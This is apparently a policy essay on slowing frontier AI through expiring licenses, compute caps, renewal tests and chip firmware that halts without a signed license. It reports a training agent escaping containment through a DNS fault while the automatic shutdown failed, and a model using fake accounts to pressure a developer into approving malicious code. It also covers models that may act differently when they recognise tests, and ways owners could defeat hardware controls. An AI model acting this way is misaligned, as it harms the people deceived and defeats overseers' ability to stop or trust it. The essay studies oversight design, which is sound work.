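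Research also requires many individually small experiments. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would therefore mainly limit a company's total computing for research and development, with a cap on individual training runs only as a backstop against evasion. The total limit would slow much of the progress that a per-run threshold misses, but it is harder to measure. A regulator can check the planned size of one run before it starts, but would have to track computing continuously across thousands of jobs to enforce a total limit.

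A threshold also works only if developers can measure it in advance, so a capability threshold would require tests during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that a company should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A rule like that could create stopping points within a run, and officials could deliberate at each one while training was paused.

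### Waits that end by themselves

A waiting period also lets officials begin deliberating before the risky step, but only for a fixed time. If a danger is visible on the first day of a *W*-day wait, and officials need *d* days to decide, where *d* is longer than *W*, the company can use the model for *d* − *W* days before they object. With a 180-day deliberation, a 90-day wait leaves 90 days of use, a 60-day wait leaves 120, and the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted for itself leaves 166. The agency in Amodei's outline could prevent this by extending the wait, but it would have to do so before the wait ended.

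A wait can slow AI research even if no official looks at the model, because researchers must use an older one in the meantime. Based on this effect, Lifland estimates, with high uncertainty, that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and a 14-day wait by about four weeks. Lifland calls it generous to assume that the longer wait would cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

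In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's latest model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. These figures fit well with Lifland's but are not independent support, because any error in the underlying model would affect both. Gould and Bostock attribute the modest effect to research continuing with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The delay is still longer than the wait, probably because slower research makes each later AI model arrive late, and that model then has to wait too.

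Whether four months is a lot depends on what the time is for. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei wrote in his September essay of gaining "an extra year or two", and they conclude that the current proposals would not provide it. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei judges delays partly by the distance between competitors. Lotz quotes him as calling Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can give up a good part of its lead this way even if, as Lifland estimates, the delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by only a few days.

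Stricter versions would give more time. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes a lag from a freeze. Under a lag, like the nine-month rule in *How to pace the US frontier*, the limit rises automatically over time. A freeze bars any model above a chosen capability level from AI research. If the law set no end date, the freeze would hold until someone lifted it, which makes it the default-off version of the same idea.

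The post rates both the lag and the freeze as about as good as, or slightly worse than, a cap on the share of computing that goes to capabilities research, and describes combining them with such a cap as ideal. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag or freeze would add longer-term benefits. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in their example spends 64% of its computing on capabilities research, so the cap would be a deep cut for a company like it. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

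All of these delays assume that companies comply. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that outsiders cannot verify even a delay in internal use without audited reports on how a company uses its computing power. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden research on machines that nobody effectively monitors. Likewise, when a license expires, further work becomes illegal, but someone still has to check that the work has stopped.

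### From the decision to the halt

Inside a cooperative company, the compliance time *e* can be very short. OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows how short it can be and what can go wrong.

In August OpenAI adopted what amounts to a small default-off rule. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity in a training run or evaluation. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, they must pause the work immediately, even if they are still debating the alert.

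An actual halt the following month took longer. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an agent in a training environment found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot on 20 September by exploiting a fault in the handling of DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

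If the August procedure applied to this run, staff should have paused it within half an hour of the alert unless they had shown the alert to be false. The halt instead took about two and a half hours. That is much shorter than a 180-day deliberation, but a fast agent with internet access can do a great deal in that time. The failure also shows that the reliability of an instruction to stop by default depends on the equipment and people that carry it out.

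OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, until 1 October. According to TechSpot, the pause also covered running those models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI expected to have to pause again. As under a default-off rule, the work stayed off until someone was satisfied that it could restart, but OpenAI itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. It added blocks at two independent layers and decided to start a fresh training run instead of continuing with the model involved.

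In November the company described a faster way to stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), explains the sequence:

1. A monitoring system finds a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
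2. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If the job does not, the software refuses the request and the model produces nothing more.

The delay can last up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores the results of recent permission checks instead of repeating the check at every request. A stored approval works much like a very short license, since the job can continue until the approval expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The halt works whether or not individual researchers have built a stop function into their own programs.

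Control Room is also default-off when it breaks down. If it fails, or if someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers, including all of OpenAI's frontier research, until service returns. The company has therefore accepted that a technical fault could cause a false stop across its most valuable work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes this system alongside the company's wider safeguards, which include training frontier models without internet access.

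Leaving *e* out of the earlier calculations makes no practical difference for a company with such a system, because even with no mistaken renewals, the average wait for a 90-day license to end is about 100,000 times as long as 35 seconds. A government could require the system to refuse all covered jobs once a license had expired, unless officials had issued a new one. At present the instruction to stop comes from OpenAI's own staff and monitors.

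The 35-second figure also applies only to model output in research. Reinforcement learning needs that output constantly, so cutting it off stops the training. Pretraining mostly adjusts a model on existing data without generating output, so it would probably need a separate shutdown. The services that OpenAI's customers use run on different infrastructure with its own procedures for withdrawing a model, as 凤凰网 notes. A halt leaves the weights intact, so the company can restart as soon as it lifts the block. If a company did not want to stop, how quickly it complied would depend on inspectors and courts, or on chips that cannot run without a fresh license.

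## What a developer must show to get permission again

An expiring license restrains a developer only if an application to renew it can fail. If the developer can renew by sending in a form, the expiry date adds little more than paperwork. If it has to prove that its model could never contribute to a catastrophe, no application can succeed, and the license becomes a ban once the first term ends. A useful test lies between the two, and the choice of test will largely determine how often officials renew a license they should have let lapse.

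### Five tests for renewal

A legislature could choose from at least five kinds of test, or combine them.

| Test | What goes in | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Completed paperwork | Forms, a risk assessment and a statement that the company followed its procedures | An official who checks that nothing is missing |
| Capability evaluations | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | Whoever sets the tests and the pass mark |
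| Independent audit | Access to the company's models, records and staff | An outside organization that reports to the regulator |
| Safety case | A structured argument and the evidence for each step | The regulator, perhaps with outside reviewers |
| Scientific consensus | Published research on whether anyone can build such systems safely | Researchers in the field, through a panel or a survey |

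A paperwork requirement is cheap and predictable, and it gives officials little room to favor one company over another. It fails because officials check that a document exists without checking whether it is true. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's condition for release is close to a paperwork requirement, since a developer can meet it by joining a program and answering requests.

Capability evaluations produce scores, so two officials looking at the same results should reach the same decision. A model that cannot help anyone make a biological weapon is also safe in that respect, even if its training went badly in other ways. But the tests become less informative as models improve. A cybersecurity blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to distinguish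 a capable model from a much more capable one. On a strict reading, a model that saturates a test has failed it, because it can do nearly all the tasks in it. A company is more likely to call the test out of date and ask for a new one. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, though less confidently than before.

A further weakness of behavioral tests is that the model may recognize them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and newer models behaved better. The two disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they noticed the evaluation. A rule with a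 fixed pass mark would treat the newer models as safer in either case.

An independent auditor can see evidence that a company would not publish. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. A regulator could demand the full version, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that this makes it hard to tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra, who works at METR, also doubts that auditors have much to verify yet, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or refute. An auditor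 can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without knowing whether those procedures are good enough.

A safety case lets the developer choose its evidence and explain why it is sufficient. This suits frontier AI because nobody has settled on the right tests for it. But a small government office then has to find any weak steps in a long argument written by people who know the model much better, and the license will be renewed if the office misses them.

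A test of scientific consensus depends more on the state of the field than on any one company's model. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. This is probably the hardest test to turn into a formality, because no company can produce a consensus by itself, although companies employ many of the relevant experts. But someone would have to decide how much agreement is enough. A scientific field also cannot settle a question every 90 days, so the test fits a long-term ban better than an expiring license.

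### Why put the burden on developers?

The best argument for making developers supply the evidence is that they already have the training records, test results and incident reports. If the regulator has to prove danger, the developer gains by volunteering as little as possible, and officials must work out which documents to ask for.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the law professor Ian Ayres and the economist Robert Gertner described a way to draw out private information. When a contract leaves something out, courts fill the gap with a standard term, usually the one most parties would have wanted. Ayres and Gertner argued that the law should sometimes use a "penalty default", a term that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has to reveal information to change it.

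One of their examples is the rule in *Hadley v Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier took too long to bring a mill's broken shaft to the engineers making a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not owe the miller the lost profits, because the miller had not told it what a delay would cost. The rule gives customers with a lot at stake a reason to say so in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

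An expiring license can give a developer a reason to hand over its results before anyone asks, because the developer wants to avoid a halt and often only it has the evidence that would prevent one. If part of that evidence is missing, the regulator can withhold the renewal until it arrives, without having to sue for it.

The comparison with contracts is imperfect, because a miller who exaggerates the importance of a shaft just pays more for carriage, while a developer that exaggerates the safety of its model gets its license. The threat of a halt should therefore lead developers to produce plenty of favorable evidence, but a regulator will still need inspectors or auditors to find the unfavorable evidence. A developer also cannot disclose a problem it has not noticed. According to the same cybersecurity blog post, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for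 misuse, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, and the company revised an earlier rating of chemical and biological risk for the worse as a result. Under 90-day licenses, officials would have renewed at least three times in that period, believing the safeguard was fully in place.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Affirmative safety* that developers should have to show that their high-risk AI work keeps risks below limits set by a regulator. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough for the work to proceed. The argument draws on industries that already handle catastrophic risk this way, such as nuclear power. In the United States, a reactor's designers must show that they expect damage to the core less than once in 10,000 years.

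Wasil and colleagues suggest several types of evidence for AI:

- Evidence from behavior includes "sandwiching" experiments, in which a novice trains a model and an expert then checks whether it learned the task or only learned to give answers that a novice would accept.
- For evidence from inside the model, a developer might receive 100 models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs. Some would follow instructions only when they inferred that someone was watching. The developer would have to pick these out by examining the models' internal workings.
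- Evidence from development could include mathematical guarantees about the model's design or the way the developer trained it.
- The developer would also have to show that it can protect its weights from theft, that its staff take safety seriously and that it can respond to an emergency.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides the work in the same way, with governments setting the limits and developers supplying the safety cases. It says this could encourage companies to release models in phases. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, would apply the principle earlier, prohibiting development above a computing threshold without affirmative evidence of safety. This would place both the burden of action and the burden of proof on those who want further development, whereas many proposals shift only the burden of proof.

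If licenses expire repeatedly, a statute would have to specify whether a risk limit applies to one license, one company or the whole industry. As an illustration, Wasil and colleagues set the acceptable risk at 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power, but they attach no time period to either figure. With six developers renewing every 90 days, officials would grant about 24 licenses a year. If each license carried exactly the permitted risk, the yearly chance would be about 1 in 4,200 for loss of control and 1 in 42 for concentration of power.

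It is also hard to show through testing that a model meets a low limit on failures. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 independent trials with no failures. A company could run that many automated trials, but making them representative of real use is difficult, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested.

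In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale extend the idea well beyond frontier models, to high-risk AI. They favor requiring justification before use, an approach they have also called "unlawfulness by default". Using a high-risk system would be unlawful until its developer showed that it is not discriminatory, manipulative, unfair or inaccurate, and that it has a legitimate legal basis and purpose.

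The proposal would be easier to apply to a hiring program than to a frontier model. An employer can run the program on past applications, compare its recommendations for men and women, and count the mistakes. No comparable record exists for a model taking control from its developers, because that has never happened. A regulator would also be asking for evidence about a system that may be more capable than any before it.

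### A ban or a formality

The main objection to affirmative safety is that if nobody can yet show that a sufficiently powerful model is safe, a regulator that applies the test literally will refuse every application. To avoid this, a regulator will have to accept weaker evidence, and may end up approving almost any application in the right format.

Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they knew of no way to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately, and of no finding about a model's internals that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Cotra wrote in September 2026 that there was still no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

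METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are probably the closest thing yet to a trial run of license renewal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that existed on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model slightly more capable overall. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across most situations without Anthropic knowing.

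Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of these particular models, and tests of their alignment. From each one alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if the pieces do not share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, and each piece cuts the odds of misalignment to a third. Four independent pieces would lower the probability to about 1%. If they all failed for the same reason, they might count as only one piece, which would leave it at 25%. Among the argument's limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models behave well because they recognize a test, which could mislead the company about both its earlier models and its new ones.

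In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

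The review was fairly light, and the reviewers relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions while the company reviewed the text.

Whether a company in this position should get its license back depends on the statute's wording. METR's judgment supports renewal if officials must decide whether the risk is low, but it points toward refusal if they must decide whether the developer has *shown* that the risk is low. The second wording puts the burden of proof on the developer, and it would have stopped work that METR thought unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

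The same split was even clearer in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

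A regulator deciding whether to renew a license can look at what happened during the previous term, so it has more evidence than it had for the first license. But an uneventful term is weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen later. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who warned after the *Challenger* disaster that earlier flights with damaged seals had not shown the next flight would be safe. The previous term is also a poor guide if the company has trained a much stronger model since its last application.

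In October 2025, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. It said Opus 4 could in theory reason in misaligned ways that the evaluations would not make obvious, but thought this unlikely, partly because the model's capabilities were limited. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and mainly questioned whether the alignment tests were sensitive enough, since the model might behave differently when it noticed them.

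Each improvement in a company's models weakens the argument that they are too limited to do great harm. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Once a company can no longer make this argument, it has to rely on its safeguards and alignment work, where METR has found the evidence less convincing.

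Reviews can also take longer than a short license lasts. METR published its October review 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and its November review after 113 days. A 90-day license issued on 15 July would have expired before either appeared. A regulator with its own staff and a legal right to documents might work faster, but it would have to review several companies at once.

### Capping research instead of judging safety

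In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) concludes that governments should not make safety cases the main way to slow AI. The post, published by the AI Futures Project, considers a system in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development until it has addressed their concerns.

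Westover expects this to fail because the evidence will be confusing and the pressure to continue will be strong. Without agreed principles for judging a safety case, auditors can find reasons to approve it, and the company goes on as before with an official endorsement. Auditors can also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover also mentions the opposite danger, that auditors might hold up work for too long, delaying AI's benefits and letting an adversary build powerful AI first.

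The post also argues that it would not be enough to judge perfectly whether deploying a given model would directly cause harm. A company could follow such judgments and still come close to building a very dangerous model. Thieves could then take the weights or the methods and finish the work elsewhere. A promise to stop later is also less convincing to rivals and foreign governments than a costly slowdown now, and by the time the company stopped, it might be too late to negotiate an international agreement. A company might also avoid releasing models or giving them risky test tasks, because bad behavior could count against it. Outsiders would then know less about what the models can do.

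Some of these objections apply only to safety cases about deployment. A license for training could require a company to secure its methods before a run begins, and Wasil and colleagues already include security in their evidence. An expiring license also sets known dates when work may stop, so a pause need not come as a complete surprise. But a broader safety case would be harder to judge. The objection that auditors lack sound methods still stands, and METR's experience with Anthropic gives it considerable support.

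As a temporary measure, Westover would restrict AI research without requiring a judgment on each model. A law could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or from using any model made after January 2026. It could also limit the computing they use for such research, perhaps to zero or to 10% of the total they use at the end of 2026. The 10% limit would be a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of a company's computing as the company bought more chips.

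The related plan by Larsen and Dean would have companies regularly disclose how they use their computing and have an independent auditor check the figures. In one of their examples, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%. The company can therefore keep most of its chips busy and earn money from them, which makes a cap less costly than a full stop.

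An auditor still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. A company could call work safety research because it makes a model more reliable, even if it also makes the model better at designing its successor. But checking how a company used its chips is probably easier than predicting whether a new model will try to escape control. Officials could also enforce the cap without first agreeing on how dangerous the company's models are.

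The main objection to a cap is that it ignores how safe a particular developer is. Suppose one company guards its model weights well and uses slower methods that make its models easier to understand, while another has poor security and ignores warnings from its own tests. If both spend 15% of their computing power on capabilities research, the cap treats them alike, and the careful company's slower methods may leave it further behind.

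The AI Futures Project accepts much of this. *How to pace the US frontier* says that well-run rules based on risk would be ideal, because companies would have a reason to cooperate on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. Companies could also advance when they had a strong safety case, which would give everyone more time to use capable AI for safety research and other benefits. The project prefers simpler limits for now because judgments about risk are subjective, and a malicious or incompetent government could misuse them. Lifland still supports giving government the power to block dangerous models, arguing that contested judgments seem unavoidable and that leaving them to officials is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

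The choice between individual permission and a cap depends partly on which institution is more likely to make serious mistakes. If a regulator can judge safety cases well and refuse bad ones, individual permission should allow more useful work for the same amount of risk. If it cannot, a cap slows development without relying on those judgments, though it may be too loose to prevent a disaster and will hold back some safe work.

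A legislature could also let a company whose permission lapsed return to the cap instead of shutting down. A company whose safety case succeeded could do research above the cap for a fixed term. Officials might then be more willing to refuse a weak case, since refusal would no longer idle the whole cluster. The company could still do some dangerous work after a lapse, so this rule would not suit a model that officials thought too risky to run at all.

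## Chips that stop without a fresh license

A company that ignores a lapsed license still has the chips and electricity to keep operating. Offline licensing would enforce the expiry in the chips themselves, without waiting for inspectors or courts.

Researchers at two American think tanks, RAND and the Center for a New American Security, described the idea in January 2024. Petrie (2024) then worked out a minimal version in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. A chipmaker could deliver this version as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip.

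### From the signature to the halt

The regulator holds a private key, a secret number that it uses to sign each license. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can confirm that a signature is genuine but cannot produce one. If anyone changes a digit of the license, the signature no longer matches. The process has four steps:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's unique device number. The regulator returns a small signed file with the device number, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work.
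2. When the chip starts up, it looks in its memory for an unused license. It checks the signature and the device number, and confirms that the license number is higher than any it has used before. If it finds no valid license, it reports an error and does no computing.
3. If the license is valid, the chip permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to its meter.
4. As the chip runs, it subtracts each clock cycle from the meter. At zero it halts and looks for another license.

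None of this requires an internet connection. The owner of a disconnected cluster could collect the device numbers and apply by email.

The device number keeps an owner from copying one license to thousands of chips, and the license number keeps the owner from loading the same license twice. An owner might also try to install older firmware that doesn't require a license. Many chips already guard against this with a hardware counter that only goes up and blocks any firmware version below a set minimum.

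In Petrie's minimal design, a chip loses the unused part of its allowance when it loses power, so a chip that restarts on the second day of a 30-day license needs a new one. Recording each license also uses up permanent memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of bits to spare. If each license took one bit and a chip had 50, the memory would last about four years with 30-day licenses and no restarts, but less than a year with weekly restarts. A chip without secure memory could instead generate a random number at each start and wait for the regulator to sign it, but then every restart would depend on the regulator responding.

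Owners would therefore want a few spare licenses for each chip, but spares also let a company keep running its chips after the regulator stops issuing new ones. Two spare 30-day licenses could delay the effect of a refusal by 60 days. Petrie suggests that regulators issue more licenses only after they receive proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its old ones. This would keep the stockpile from growing, but the owner would still have the spares the regulator had allowed.

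### Why a missing permission works better than a stop signal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, which could check the work, sign statements about it or block it. If someone tried to break into the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

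The design can support an operating license that ends unless an authority renews it. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch, because the owner controls what information reaches the device. An owner could defeat an order to stop by unplugging the network cable or filtering out the message. But when a chip runs only until its license is used up, blocking messages also blocks the next license, and the owner cannot forge one without the private key. A lab's own software halt, such as OpenAI's, can rely on a stop signal because the company wants the signal to arrive.

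The argument assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the meter or the halting mechanism. If the owner cooperates, a stop signal is faster than waiting for a license to run out, so a government might want both.

### What a 30-day license allows

To write a license, the regulator has to convert a period of time into an allowance. The example below uses assumed round numbers for a chip like Nvidia's H100, a widely used data center processor. The chip runs at 1.8 billion cycles a second and can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a real training run achieves 40%. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the allowance for one chip is

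1.8 × 10⁹ × 2,592,000 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ cycles.

In that time the chip performs 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 10²¹ useful operations. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for training a frontier system, so the table uses a cluster of that size. The table's first row is the sample license in Petrie's paper.

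| License | Cycles per chip | Useful operations, one chip | Useful operations, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie's sample, about 6 days | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

A 30-day license would thus let this cluster complete roughly one run at the 10²⁶ threshold in the two Senate bills, and a 90-day license would allow three. For lower limits, 30 days is far too long. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) mentions 10²⁵ operations as a possible initial ceiling for a training run, which the cluster would pass in about three days.

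Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations on this cluster, which would take about 145 days. The regulator could authorize the run in five installments of 10²⁶ operations, each lasting 29 days and using 4.5 × 10¹⁵ cycles per chip. For every installment, the regulator would sign 100,000 files, one for each chip. Before an installment ran out, the company would test the partly trained model and send the regulator the results. If the regulator refused the third installment, the chips would stop with two-fifths of the training done.

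If the company moved the run to 200,000 chips, the regulator would have to halve each chip's allowance to keep the installment the same size. The regulator would see the change from the device numbers in the applications, information it would not get from a license that only had an end date.

The ration is inexact because a cycle meter measures a chip's running time rather than the number of operations it performed. To guarantee that an installment stayed below 10²⁶ operations, the regulator would have to assume peak speed and allow only 11.6 days. A company working at 40% efficiency would then use up its installment after 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The meter also doesn't distinguish training from other work. If the company held licenses for another 100,000 chips that served its customers, it could switch them to training and double the size of the run.

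Guarantee processors could fix the second problem. Each would attach a signed receipt to its results, stating how many operations went into them. The processors could add up these receipts, going back to a model's random starting weights, to get the total for that model. A license could then set a limit for a specific training run.

### Choosing the unit and the key holders

Clock cycles are the simplest unit to meter. Every AI chip can count them, and Petrie aimed only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives such as energy, arithmetic operations and data moved between chips. Counting arithmetic would match the thresholds in AI bills better, but a meter on one kind of arithmetic unit would miss work the owner moved to another. Heavy traffic between chips is a sign of training or running a large model across many of them. A meter that tracked several of these quantities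 would be harder to fool.

A license that expires on a calendar date would be easier for officials to administer, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not set back. A license that counts cycles needs no such clock, but it does not expire while unused, so stockpiling is a problem.

Who signs the licenses matters more than the unit. Petrie would keep chipmakers out of licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest, though they could distribute the signed licenses from their existing servers. To guard against a stolen key, each license might need signatures from all of several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two-thirds.

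If *n* governments hold keys and a license needs *m* signatures, a thief must steal *m* keys to forge one, and *n* − *m* + 1 governments can block one by not signing. With three governments, the options are:

- **Any one signature is enough.** A single stolen key keeps every chip running, and all three governments must refuse to stop it.
- **All three must sign.** A thief needs all three keys, but one government can halt the chips, whether it means to or merely has a backlog.
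- **Two must sign.** It takes two keys to forge a license and two refusals to block one.

The last option protects best against a single careless or hostile government, and permission still lapses if two governments do nothing. But chipmakers sign their firmware with a separate key. Someone who stole that key, or an employee who misused it, could produce firmware that ignored licenses, regardless of how many governments had to sign them.

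### Stopping everything or only the dangerous run

A general license covers any use of a chip, so letting it lapse stops the company from serving customers as well as from doing research. A license for a single run would stop only that run if it lapsed, but the hardware would have to identify the run, which requires something like a guarantee processor.

Chips could also slow down instead of stopping. This would be less disruptive for customers but would give much less protection. At a tenth of normal speed, the cluster in the example would still complete 10²⁵ operations in 29 days.

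Petrie and colleagues suggest a better compromise, in which a chip without a license falls back on a baseline set of rules. It might keep working in a cluster too small to be dangerous, or run only workloads that an authority had already signed as safe, such as a particular model with its safeguards in place. Most chips that serve customers could then operate without a license. But the authorities would struggle to force owners to update the baseline, so any loophole in it could last as long as the chips do. A model they had approved irrevocably might also later prove dangerous.

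### Old chips, tampering and small jobs

Offline licensing restrains only the chips that have it installed. Millions of AI chips are already in use, and their owners have no reason to install firmware that can shut those chips down. Petrie suggests that governments require the update where they can. Elsewhere, governments could make it a condition for favorable treatment in future chip exports, or chipmakers could make it a condition of the warranty. The plan works best for companies that keep buying new chips, which includes every frontier developer, but it would not reach owners who are content with old ones.

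The attacker may be the chip's owner, who has unlimited time alone with the hardware, whereas most chip security protects the owner from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they will spend and how much they fear discovery. An American company that receives inspectors has a lot to lose if the inspectors find opened chips, so a firmware design might deter it. A government that has seized a foreign data center may not care about being discovered, and Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attack.

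A large number of chips helps the regulator if each one must be altered separately. If altering one chip took a skilled technician a day, altering 100,000 would take about 400 working years. A software flaw is worse for the regulator because an owner could exploit it on every chip at once. Petrie warns that one faulty firmware release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose owners don't update them.

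Licensing also does little about work that needs few chips. Petrie and colleagues expect their system to govern only the most computing-intensive frontier, since determined groups will always find some unlicensed hardware. A company could also train a model on licensed chips, then copy the weights to unlicensed ones and improve it there. Petrie and colleagues think this is somewhat unlikely to improve the model more than a tenfold increase in computing would, and they suggest setting thresholds low enough to allow for it. Alternatively, guarantee processors could encrypt the weights so that only approved devices could run the model. That would keep the model off unlicensed chips, but it would not stop people from using small experiments to find ways to train with less computing.

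### Nvidia's case against remote shut-off

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has publicly rejected remote shut-off features. In July 2025, soon after the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of its H20 chip to China, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained a backdoor, PC Gamer reported. Nvidia said it did not. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., then set out the company's position in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

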